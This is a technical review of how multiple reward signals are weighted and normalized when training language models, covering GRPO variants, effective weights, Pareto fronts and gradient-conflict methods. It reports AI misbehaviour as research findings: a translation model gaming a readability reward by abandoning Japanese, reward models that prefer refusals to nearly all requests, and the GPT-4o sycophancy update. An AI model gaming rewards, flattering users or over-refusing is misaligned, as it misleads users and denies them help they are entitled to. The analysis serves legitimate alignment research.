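A bundle of proxies can be asymmetric even when every pair in it is symmetric. Suppose four proxies each have a weight and a variance of 1. Three of them have correlations of 0.6 with one another, and the fourth, D, has a correlation of −0.4 with each of the three. The covariance of each of the first three with the scalarized score is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.8. For D it is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. D declines because it is negatively correlated with three proxies, while each of those is negatively correlated only with D. The developer would have to raise D's weight above 1.2 for D to rise at all, and to about 2.43 for it to rise as fast as the others.

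Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured this effect while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. They rewarded accuracy, format, length and structure, but set the last three rewards to zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive, so the rewards rose and fell together largely by design. In a weighted sum of the normalized rewards, covariance between different rewards accounted for 34% of the variance with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. These percentages may overstate or understate the effect within a single prompt because they use correlations across whole batches, which mix differences between responses to one prompt with differences between prompts.

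Whether developers should correct for a cluster depends on what they intended the weights to mean. If each proxy stands for a separate goal, each should keep its full weight, even if the goals are correlated. But if three proxies measure the same quality, that quality is counted three times, which the developers may not have intended.

Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction called *whitening*. It converts the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and applies the developer's weights to those components. With three or four rewards, their method reached a higher training reward than an existing method in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve.

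Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. If two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger, the second reward's weight becomes negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). In a math experiment with weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, that threshold is 0.55, and the correlation reached about 0.98. Whitening changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, so an accurate answer without the required format earned more than an accurate answer with it. During training, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

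### Helpfulness and safety in both directions

Researchers have looked for asymmetry most often between helpfulness and harmlessness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety and helpfulness in both orders. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated jobs in which a model uses tools over several steps. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medication without saying how much. Before training, one model guessed a dose and entered it, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

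Plaut measured how much of the difference between a safety-only model and a helpfulness-only model remained after a second round of training. On average, 84% of the difference in safety remained after training on helpfulness. When safety training came second, only 11% or 4% of the difference in helpfulness remained, depending on how far training allowed the model to move. Across individual models, that share ranged from −21% to 40%.

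This apparently strong asymmetry may only mean that the safety training was more powerful. In the idealized update, the order of training makes no difference, because multiplying by exp(tA) and then by exp(uB) gives the same result as the reverse. Plaut's models roughly fit this, since in both orders they ended up closer to the safety-only model than to the helpfulness-only one. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but could not rule that out.

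Across all the training configurations, changes in safety and helpfulness followed a downward-sloping line, which accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores together produced a result on the same line, though that setup had much less usable data. In the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). The data pooled attempts by 27 models, some good at both, which may have hidden a trade-off within each model's behavior. Plaut's method, direct preference optimization, learns from fixed pairs of better and worse attempts instead of fresh samples, so the covariance rule doesn't apply directly.

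Other work has found little tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each objective as a direction in a model's parameter space and adds adjustable amounts of both. The two directions had a moderate positive similarity, and increasing either amount produced only mild trade-offs. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares sample responses from models with harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8. Both models refused to write sexually explicit fiction, but only the one with the lower weight offered to write a romantic scene instead. On a question about a personal relationship, the two gave essentially the same advice in different tones. These are only examples, but they fit what happens when harmlessness is at its ceiling. If every plausible answer to a prompt is harmless, harmlessness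 has no variance there and cannot affect helpfulness to first order. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on how many prompts in the test invite harmful answers.

### The tension inside reward models

The two goals can also interfere while developers train the reward model, before they train a policy. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) on a public dataset of human preferences with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. A third learned from the helpfulness part, a third from the harmlessness part and a third from both.

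Mixing the data reduced accuracy more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tests, the helpfulness-only models chose the better response about 51% of the time and the mixed models about 50%. On the eight harmlessness tests, accuracy fell from about 71% for the harmlessness-only models to 61% for the mixed ones. An imbalance between the two parts of the dataset could also produce this difference.

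The ten-point drop also averages over large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 96% to 42% on dangerous requests, where the correct choice is a refusal, and rose from 6% to 64% on harmless requests that sound alarming, where the correct choice is an answer. The harmlessness-only models had learned to prefer refusals for almost all requests.

To see how the models represent helpfulness and harmlessness, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data and switched them off. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness-only model lowered its harmlessness scores by about 12 points and raised its helpfulness scores by about 1. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in a helpfulness-only model lowered its helpfulness scores by about 7 points and raised its harmlessness scores by about 5. They conclude that each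 set of neurons supports its own goal and often suppresses the other.

The detailed results also allow a simpler explanation. In 17 of the tests, the model chooses between two responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Switching off the neurons moved accuracy toward 50% in all 17, for both types of model. For example, the helpfulness-only models had almost never preferred the response that refused a dangerous request, so any damage that made their choices more random would have raised their accuracy on that test. The gains on the opposite goal may therefore reflect a weaker model rather than the removal of neurons that suppressed that goal.

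The mixed models provide better evidence of conflict. About half of the neurons linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. Switching off these shared neurons in a mixed model lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to either goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

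Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the mixed model and checked whether the two replacements changed its accuracy in the same direction. A score of +1 means they always did and −1 means they never did. On harmlessness tests the score was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so activations from the two single-goal models usually changed accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests the scores were −0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones, too close to zero to indicate much conflict. In these small models, the clearest signs of competition for shared neurons appear on harmlessness tests, where mixing the data also lowered performance more.

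## How weights and reward scales set each proxy's real influence

A proxy's nominal weight multiplies its score, but training depends only on how scores differ between responses. A lightly weighted proxy whose scores vary widely can therefore dominate a heavily weighted one that gives every response about the same score.

### Effective weight

By the covariance rule, a small step changes proxy j by η Cov(r_j, s). Dividing by the proxy's standard deviation σ_j expresses the change in units of the proxy's own spread. The result is η σ_s Corr(r_j, s), where σ_s is the standard deviation of the scalarized score. The factor η σ_s is the same for every proxy, so the correlation shows how far each proxy moves relative to the others. If the proxies are uncorrelated,

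Corr(r_j, s) = λ_j σ_j / σ_s

Doubling the spread of a proxy's scores therefore has the same effect as doubling its weight. If the proxies are correlated, each of the others adds a term:

Corr(r_j, s) = (λ_j σ_j + Σ_{k≠j} λ_k σ_k ρ_jk) / σ_s

where ρ_jk is the correlation between proxies j and k.

Exam designers have the same problem when they combine the parts of a test into one grade. They call the share of the total variance that a part supplies its *effective weight*. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, gives a formula that, in the notation used here, is

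e_j = λ_j Cov(r_j, s) / Var(s)

The effective weights of all the proxies add up to one. For uncorrelated proxies, each is the square of the correlation above.

The table applies both formulas to the earlier three-proxy example, in which A's standard deviation is twice that of B or C.

| Nominal weights of A, B, C | Correlations with the score | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.84, 0.77, 0.15 | 65%, 29%, 6% |
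| 2, 1, 1 | 0.95, 0.68, −0.05 | 86%, 15%, −1% |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.65, 0.81, 0.38 | 35%, 44%, 21% |

Equal nominal weights give A eleven times the effective weight of C. Dividing each proxy by its standard deviation, as in the last row, removes the difference in scale but still leaves B with twice the effective weight of C. This gap remains because B's positive correlation with A raises its effective weight, while C's negative correlation with A lowers it.

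Effective weights need careful interpretation when proxies are correlated, because the formula's even split of the covariance between two proxies is only a convention. Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a part's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguously defined only if the parts are uncorrelated.

A large effective weight can also come from noise. Brennan analyzes an exam in which 100 multiple-choice questions are weighted to supply 60% of the available points and four written questions supply the rest. The multiple-choice questions account for 58% of the variance in test-takers' underlying ability scores, close to the intended share, but the written questions account for 68% of the variance due to measurement error. A reward model with noisy scores can similarly dominate the combined reward without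 supplying much information about quality.

### What GRPO does with several rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training language models with reinforcement learning. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, adds up the weighted rewards of each response, and computes the advantage as

A_i = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. All the responses to a prompt share one denominator, so the division doesn't change the balance between proxies on that prompt. It does change how much each prompt counts.

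Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups, the correlation of each reward with GRPO's advantage follows the formula above, so rewards with higher variance have more influence on the advantage. Their example uses two simulated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the rewards are independent, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, and effective weights of 4% and 96%.

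In a second simulation, a small network chose among 50 actions. Three rewards measured the same underlying value of each action, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or failed to improve on the two less noisy rewards, because random variation in the noisiest one made up most of the total.

Their translation experiments show the same problem in language models. One reward, BLEURT, measured translation accuracy, and the other measured readability, with scores that varied more. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to translate English into Japanese raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. A separate language model comparing translations chose the GRPO model's output over the original model's only 36% of the time.

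The proposed method, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. In the same Japanese experiment, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66, and the judge preferred the new model 69% of the time.

Repairing the reward worked almost as well, since unequal influence did the most damage when one of the rewards had a loophole. In the English-to-Chinese experiment, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced these shares to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the two methods then won 71.5% and 74.0% of comparisons with the original model.

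### Different combinations, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect of GRPO's normalization. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and two rewards each score a response 0 or 1. If the first response scores 0 on both rewards and the second scores 1 on only one of them, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second response instead scores 1 on both, the totals are 0 and 2.

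GRPO assigns the same advantages in both cases, so a response gets no more credit for passing two tests than for passing one. For totals of 0 and 1, the deviations from the mean are ±0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are ±0.7071. For totals of 0 and 2, the deviations and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still ±0.7071.

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. In the first case, one reward differs between the responses and contributes ±0.7071, while the other is constant and contributes nothing. In the second case, both rewards contribute ±0.7071, so the advantages are ±1.4142. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole batch. This stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards but preserves the difference between the two prompts.

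Separate normalization can also distinguish between responses with the same total. Suppose only the first of four responses passes test 1, and only the second and third pass test 2. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives each of the first three responses an advantage of 0.5. Before its batch step, GDPO gives 0.63 to the first response and 0.37 to each of the next two, because fewer responses passed test 1. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to continuous rewards for image captions. With the other responses fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends only on the total of its rewards.

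Whether identical advantages for different reward combinations are a flaw depends on what the designer intended. A designer who gives two tests equal weight treats passing either one as equally good, and identical advantages are consistent with that choice. Losing the difference between totals of 1 and 2 is harder to defend, since both tests were supposed to count. Normalizing each reward separately doesn't always recover the lost information. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives nonzero advantages when three responses each have a total of 1, with one reward being (1, 1, 0) across the responses and the other (0, 0, 1). That is true of each reward alone, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly.

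They compared the methods on tool calling, with one reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the calls and another of 0 or 1 for following the required format. The table shows averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
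| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

A model twice as large showed smaller gains, from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in format. The third row is surprising because removing the division restores the difference between totals of 1 and 2, yet the model never learned the format. Both versions of GRPO balance the two rewards identically on any given prompt, so the failure must come from the size of the updates or from how much each prompt counted.

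### When one reward is much easier

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve competition math problems within 4,000 tokens. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and the other gave 1 for staying within the limit. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dipped. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the original model had answered 29.8% correctly and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its responses. After GRPO training, it answered 23.1% correctly and exceeded the limit in 10.8% of responses. After GDPO training, the figures were 29.4% and 6.5%.

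The obvious remedy is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tested a *conditional reward*, which gives the point for length only if the answer is correct. The table shows the share of AIME responses that exceeded the length limit, which was 85.6% before training.

| Length weight | GRPO, ordinary reward | GDPO, ordinary reward | GRPO, conditional reward | GDPO, conditional reward |
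|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary reward, halving the weight changed little. The model clearly wrote more long answers only at a weight of 0.25, and it still stayed within the limit at least 95% of the time.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the policy can choose, for each problem, whether to stop within the limit or keep working. Under a plain weighted sum, continuing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the length weight. If extra work raises that chance from 10% to 30%, the gain of 0.2 is smaller than every weight in the table. Weights between 0.25 and 1 lead to different choices only on problems where extra work adds more than 25 percentage points, and there may be few of those.

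Under the conditional reward, a short wrong answer now earns nothing, so the expected reward for stopping early is (1 + w) times the chance that the short answer is correct, where w is the length weight. Even with w = 1, that is only 0.2 for the problem above, so continuing is better, with an expected reward of 0.3. On an easy problem, where extra work raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%, stopping early is still better at every weight in the table. This fits the results with GDPO at a weight of 1, where the model exceeded the limit on 12.3% of AIME responses but only 1.4% of responses to the easier MATH problems.

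Accuracy also improved, with GDPO averaging between 68.6% and 69.3% over five sets of problems with the ordinary reward and between 70.4% and 71.2% with the conditional one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model responds more predictably to weights once the length reward is conditional. The GRPO results support this, but under GDPO almost all the change in long AIME answers came from lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.75.

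Other bundles use conditions for different purposes. Ye and colleagues award points for good writing only if a caption's length is within a certain range relative to a reference caption. They set both limits because a model can mention more of the image by writing a longer caption and make fewer mistakes by writing a shorter one. The coding bundle in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) rewards fast programs only if they pass every test.

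A conditional reward also makes proxies more correlated, as in the tool-calling bundle that Olaleye and colleagues studied.

### The case against normalizing

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation discards the information in its scale. Suppose a correct response gets 1 for correctness and 0.90 for tone, while a wrong response gets 0 and 0.91. With equal weights, the raw totals are 1.90 and 0.91, which favors the correct response. After each reward is normalized separately, the correct response gets +0.7071 for correctness and −0.7071 for tone, and the wrong response gets the reverse. Both responses then have an advantage of zero, because a 0.01 difference in tone, which may be noise, cancels the whole difference in correctness.

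Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect multiplies each reward by λ_j/σ_j(x), where σ_j(x) is the reward's standard deviation on prompt x. A reward's real weight therefore changes from prompt to prompt and is largest where its scores hardly vary. A reward can keep a large weight even when it is close to its maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an almost perfect format score, in which GDPO prefers a less correct response because its format is slightly better.

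Low reward variance also makes the estimated gradient noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) studies a single normalized reward and derives a lower limit on the variance of the estimated gradient. With everything else equal, this limit is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the reward's standard deviation quadruples the limit.

The size of the distortion depends on the type of reward. In groups of four responses, a yes/no reward that varies at all has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58, as Olaleye and colleagues point out, so normalization hardly changes its relative weight. In groups of 16, which Liu and colleagues used for math, the standard deviation ranges from 0.25 to 0.52, and the weight can change by a factor of about two. The weight of a continuous reward can change by far more.

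Normalization also overrides a deliberate choice of scale. Multiplying a reward by ten has no effect on MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues count as an advantage because developers often don't know the natural scale of a reward model. But a developer who sets the penalty for a security failure at ten times the reward for good style would lose that priority, though they could restore it by applying weights after normalization, as GDPO allows. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are unsuitable when some goals matter more or some reward models are less reliable.

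Experimental results are mixed. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems with equal weights on correctness and length. Average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training on a plain weighted sum, and 13.4% after GDPO. All three models kept at least 90% of their responses within the length limit. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 46.3% for the weighted sum and 14.7% for GDPO.

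The collapse seems to come from GDPO's final normalization across the batch, or from some detail of the implementation, rather than from normalizing each reward separately. Another of Jiang and colleagues' baselines normalized each reward separately but skipped the batch step, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached 38.8%. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that their runs sometimes failed to converge without the batch step. On tool calling, Jiang and colleagues' own GDPO models were slightly more accurate than those trained on the weighted sum.

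Hu and colleagues found little difference between GRPO and GDPO on programming problems. Their average scores over four test sets were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three of four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

Both *DVAO* and *CorrGRPO* propose methods of their own that did better than GDPO in these comparisons, and both methods keep the designer's original balance between rewards. The method in *DVAO* normalizes each reward and then multiplies it by a weight proportional to its standard deviation. The two operations cancel, leaving

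A_i = Σ_j λ_j (r_j,i − mean(r_j)) / Σ_j λ_j σ_j

The numerator is the same as in GRPO, but the denominator is always at least as large as GRPO's, so the updates are smaller, especially on prompts where the rewards conflict. On the math problems, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% accuracy and kept 99.9% of its responses within the limit.

CorrGRPO also keeps GRPO's numerator and replaces the covariances in its denominator with correlations. Hu and colleagues motivate this with an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance in the total. But the new denominator is the same for every response in a group, so the high-variance reward still determines which responses score above average. CorrGRPO's average pass rate was still 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to rebalancing rewards may instead come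 from changing the size of the updates on different prompts.

A compromise is to measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on a reference set, and keep them fixed during training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does this to put yes/no checks and a reward model's continuous scores on a common scale. The developer's weights then keep the same meaning throughout training, and a reward that barely varies on one prompt has little influence there. When Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed scales for translation, the model did almost as well as with MO-GRPO and did not exploit the readability reward. They caution that the right scale differs between kinds of text.

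*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalizing rewards is itself a way of choosing their weights. Normalization helps most when the reward scales are arbitrary, but conflicting rewards can still interfere after it. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on either prompt faithfulness or human preference alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%, while training on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by only 6.8%.

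### Trade-off curves

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning study how weights affect a fully trained policy. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average score on proxy A (a) on the horizontal axis and its average score on proxy B (b) on the vertical axis. The upper-right edge of the attainable points is the Pareto front, or trade-off curve. Points with the same weighted sum λ_A a + λ_B b lie on a straight line with slope −λ_A/λ_B. Maximizing the sum means sliding this line up and to the right until it touches the last attainable point. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at that point is also −λ_A/λ_B.

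The shape of the curve therefore determines how the policy responds to a change in weights. Suppose three policies have scores on A and B of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.52) and (1, 0), so the curve is nearly straight. If λ_A/λ_B is 0.95, the best policy is (0, 1), which scores 0 on A. If the ratio is 1.05, the best is (1, 0), which scores 0 on B. The balanced policy is best only when the ratio is between about 0.96 and 1.04.

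If the balanced policy instead scores (0.9, 0.8), the curve bends sharply, and that policy wins at any ratio of A's weight to B's from about 0.22 to 8. Within that range, a developer could increase A's relative weight thirtyfold without changing which policy wins. The length experiment with the ordinary reward was somewhat similar, since a fourfold change in the weight had only a small effect.

With a KL penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the weights instead of jumping. It is the starting policy with each probability multiplied by exp(s/β) and then rescaled. Raising λ_A by a small amount δ raises A's average by about δ Var(A)/β, where the variance is computed on the current best policy. If the penalty is weak (small β), the change can still be steep enough to look like a jump.

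Raising λ_A with λ_B fixed can never lower A, provided that training finds the best policy each time. Let (a, b) be the best outcome under λ_A and (a′, b′) the best under a larger weight λ′_A. Then

λ_A a + λ_B b ≥ λ_A a′ + λ_B b′ and λ′_A a′ + λ_B b′ ≥ λ′_A a + λ_B b

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′_A − λ_A)(a′ − a) ≥ 0, so a′ is at least as large as a. The same argument works with more proxies. In the earlier experiment on process models, the syntax score was lower when syntax received 60% of the weight than when all the weights were equal. If the other rewards shared the remaining weight equally, the trade-off curve cannot explain the lower score, so either training stopped short of the best policy or the test scores departed from the training rewards.

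A weighted sum can miss part of a front, as in the earlier example of a balanced model between two extreme ones. If the front has a dent, the sliding line touches the points on either side of the dent but none inside it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that weighted sums recover the whole front when it is convex, meaning it has no dents.

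Dents in the Pareto front disappear if training can produce any distribution over responses. Average scores are linear in response probabilities, so a policy that mixes two distributions 30/70 averages their scores in the same proportion. Every point on a straight line between two attainable points is therefore attainable, and these lines fill any dent. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result for reinforcement learning. When policies can act at random, the attainable scores form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and weighted sums can find every policy on its front.

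The flat faces cause jumps again. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the corners are deterministic policies, and with K objectives, any point on the front is a mixture of at most K of them. Most weights select a single corner. At the one weight ratio that matches the slope of an edge, every mixture along that edge has the same weighted sum, so the score doesn't favor a balanced mixture over either end. A developer who wants a particular point on the edge needs another method, such as a KL penalty or a minimum requirement on one proxy.

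A real language model has finitely many parameters and shares them across all prompts, so it may be unable to represent every mixture, and training may not find the best policy it can represent. Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on correctness from 0.1 to 0.9 to trace trade-off curves. Models trained on the plain weighted sum soon stopped responding to the weight. With separate normalization, the results moved erratically, whether or not the batch step was included. Mixtures may also be undesirable. A chatbot that gives careful answers to half its users and terse ones to the rest has balanced average scores, but perhaps no user gets a balanced answer.

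### The GPT-4o update

A new reward can reduce the influence of an existing one, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows. OpenAI added a reward based on user ratings and changed the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal. The company also said that user ratings can favor agreeable responses and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

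A reward can lose influence without any change in its nominal weight. Suppose the primary reward has a weight and a variance of 1, and the developer adds an uncorrelated reward with the same variance and a weight of 0.6. The variance of the total rises to 1.36, and the primary reward's effective weight, its share of that variance, falls from 100% to 74%. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the total, as GRPO does, the primary reward's contribution to each advantage also shrinks by 14%.

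Under the covariance rule, sycophancy could then switch from decreasing to increasing. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.2 with the primary reward and +0.4 with user ratings. Training reduces sycophancy if the weight on user ratings is below 0.5 and increases it if the weight is higher. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights or covariances.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

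Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, though OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone. None of the company's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to its good test results and released the model. Its small user trial had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to please users at their expense. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the measured results look good.

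## Conflicts in shared parameters and what joint training does in experiments

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update based on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Two proxies can therefore interfere even if their scores don't covary on any single prompt.

### Gradient conflict

Let g_A be the gradient of the average score on proxy A, the direction in parameter space in which that score rises fastest. A small step of size α along g_A changes the average score on proxy B by

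ΔB ≈ α g_A · g_B

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the matching components of the two gradients and add up the results. A negative inner product means that the gradients point in opposing directions, which researchers call *gradient conflict*, and the step that raises A lowers B. When training uses a weighted sum, B also has a term of its own:

ΔB ≈ α (λ_B |g_B|² + λ_A g_A · g_B)

As in the covariance rule, B falls only when the cross term is negative and larger in magnitude than B's own term.

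The two rules coincide in an ideal case. Suppose every response has its own adjustable logit, so each probability can move freely, and the optimizer takes a *natural gradient* step, which measures distance by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. Lu and Jiang prove that pressure on A then changes B by η Cov(A, B).

With ordinary gradient steps, the rules can disagree even when every probability is free. The inner product is then

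g_A · g_B = Σ p(y)² (A(y) − Ā)(B(y) − B̄)

The inner product weights each response by p(y)², while the covariance uses p(y), so common responses count for more in the gradient. Suppose there are three possible responses. One has probability 80% and scores 1 on A and 11 on B, another has probability 10% and scores 12 on both, and the third has probability 10% and scores 0 on both. The covariance is +3.2, so the idealized update raises B along with A. The inner product is −0.24, so an ordinary gradient step on A lowers B. That step mainly makes the common response less likely, because its A score is slightly below average, and some of the probability it loses goes to the response that scores 0 on both.

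In a real network, different responses also affect one another. If y and y′ are independent samples from the policy, possibly for different prompts, then

g_A · g_B = E[(A(y) − Ā)(B(y′) − B̄) K(y, y′)]

where Ā and B̄ are the averages for each response's own prompt. K is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y) and log π(y′), and it measures how much a step that makes y more likely also makes y′ more likely. If every response had its own logit, only pairs with y = y′ would contribute. In a network, other pairs contribute too. For example, suppose safety scores vary only on dangerous prompts and helpfulness scores vary only on harmless ones. Their covariance is zero on every prompt. But if teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones, the gradients conflict.

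### Methods that change the update

Most methods for handling gradient conflict come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, each with its own loss. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

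Take a model with two parameters, and let g_A = (4, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. The plain sum is (3, 1). Its inner product with g_A is 12 and with g_B is −2, so a step in this direction raises A and lowers B. PCGrad replaces the two gradients with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B = (4, 0) + 2 (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g_B − (g_A · g_B / |g_A|²) g_A = (−1, 1) + ¼ (4, 0) = (0, 1)

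Their sum is (2, 3), which has inner products of 8 and 1 with the original gradients, so both scores rise. The total gain is 9, compared with 10 for the plain sum, so PCGrad reduces the total gain to keep B's score from falling.

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) moves along the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, that is about (0.15, 0.77), which raises both scores equally. If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every objective to first order, and MGDA stops. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted the algorithm to deep networks, using an approximation that avoids computing a separate gradient for each task.

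GradNorm (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the weights of the gradients without using their directions. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), it is meant to keep the weighted gradients similar in size and the tasks learning at a similar pace.

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of update as a negotiation with one player per objective. Its method, Nash-MTL, chooses the direction that maximizes the product of the players' gains, where each gain is the first-order improvement in that player's objective. Multiplying one objective by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the chosen direction stays the same. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) raises each gain to a power, which lets a designer favor some objectives over others.

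The table applies these methods to the example and gives the first-order changes for a step of length 1, so that the methods can be compared. The GradNorm entry assumes that both objectives are being learned at the same pace, in which case it agrees with Nash-MTL.

| Method | Weight on B relative to A | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | +3.79 | −0.63 |
| PCGrad | 2.4 | +2.22 | +0.28 |
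| GradNorm, Nash-MTL | 2.83 | +1.53 | +0.54 |
| MGDA | 3.33 | +0.78 | +0.78 |

Each method takes a weighted sum of the same two gradients. Any weight on B between 2 and 4 times the weight on A raises both scores here, so a developer could get the same directions by choosing the weights by hand. The methods set the weights automatically and can change them at every step.

PCGrad and MGDA both stop updating the parameters when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If g_A is (4, 0) and g_B is (−1, 0), both of PCGrad's projected gradients are zero, and so is MGDA's shortest weighted average. Following the plain sum of the gradients would still gain 12 points on A for every 3 lost on B.

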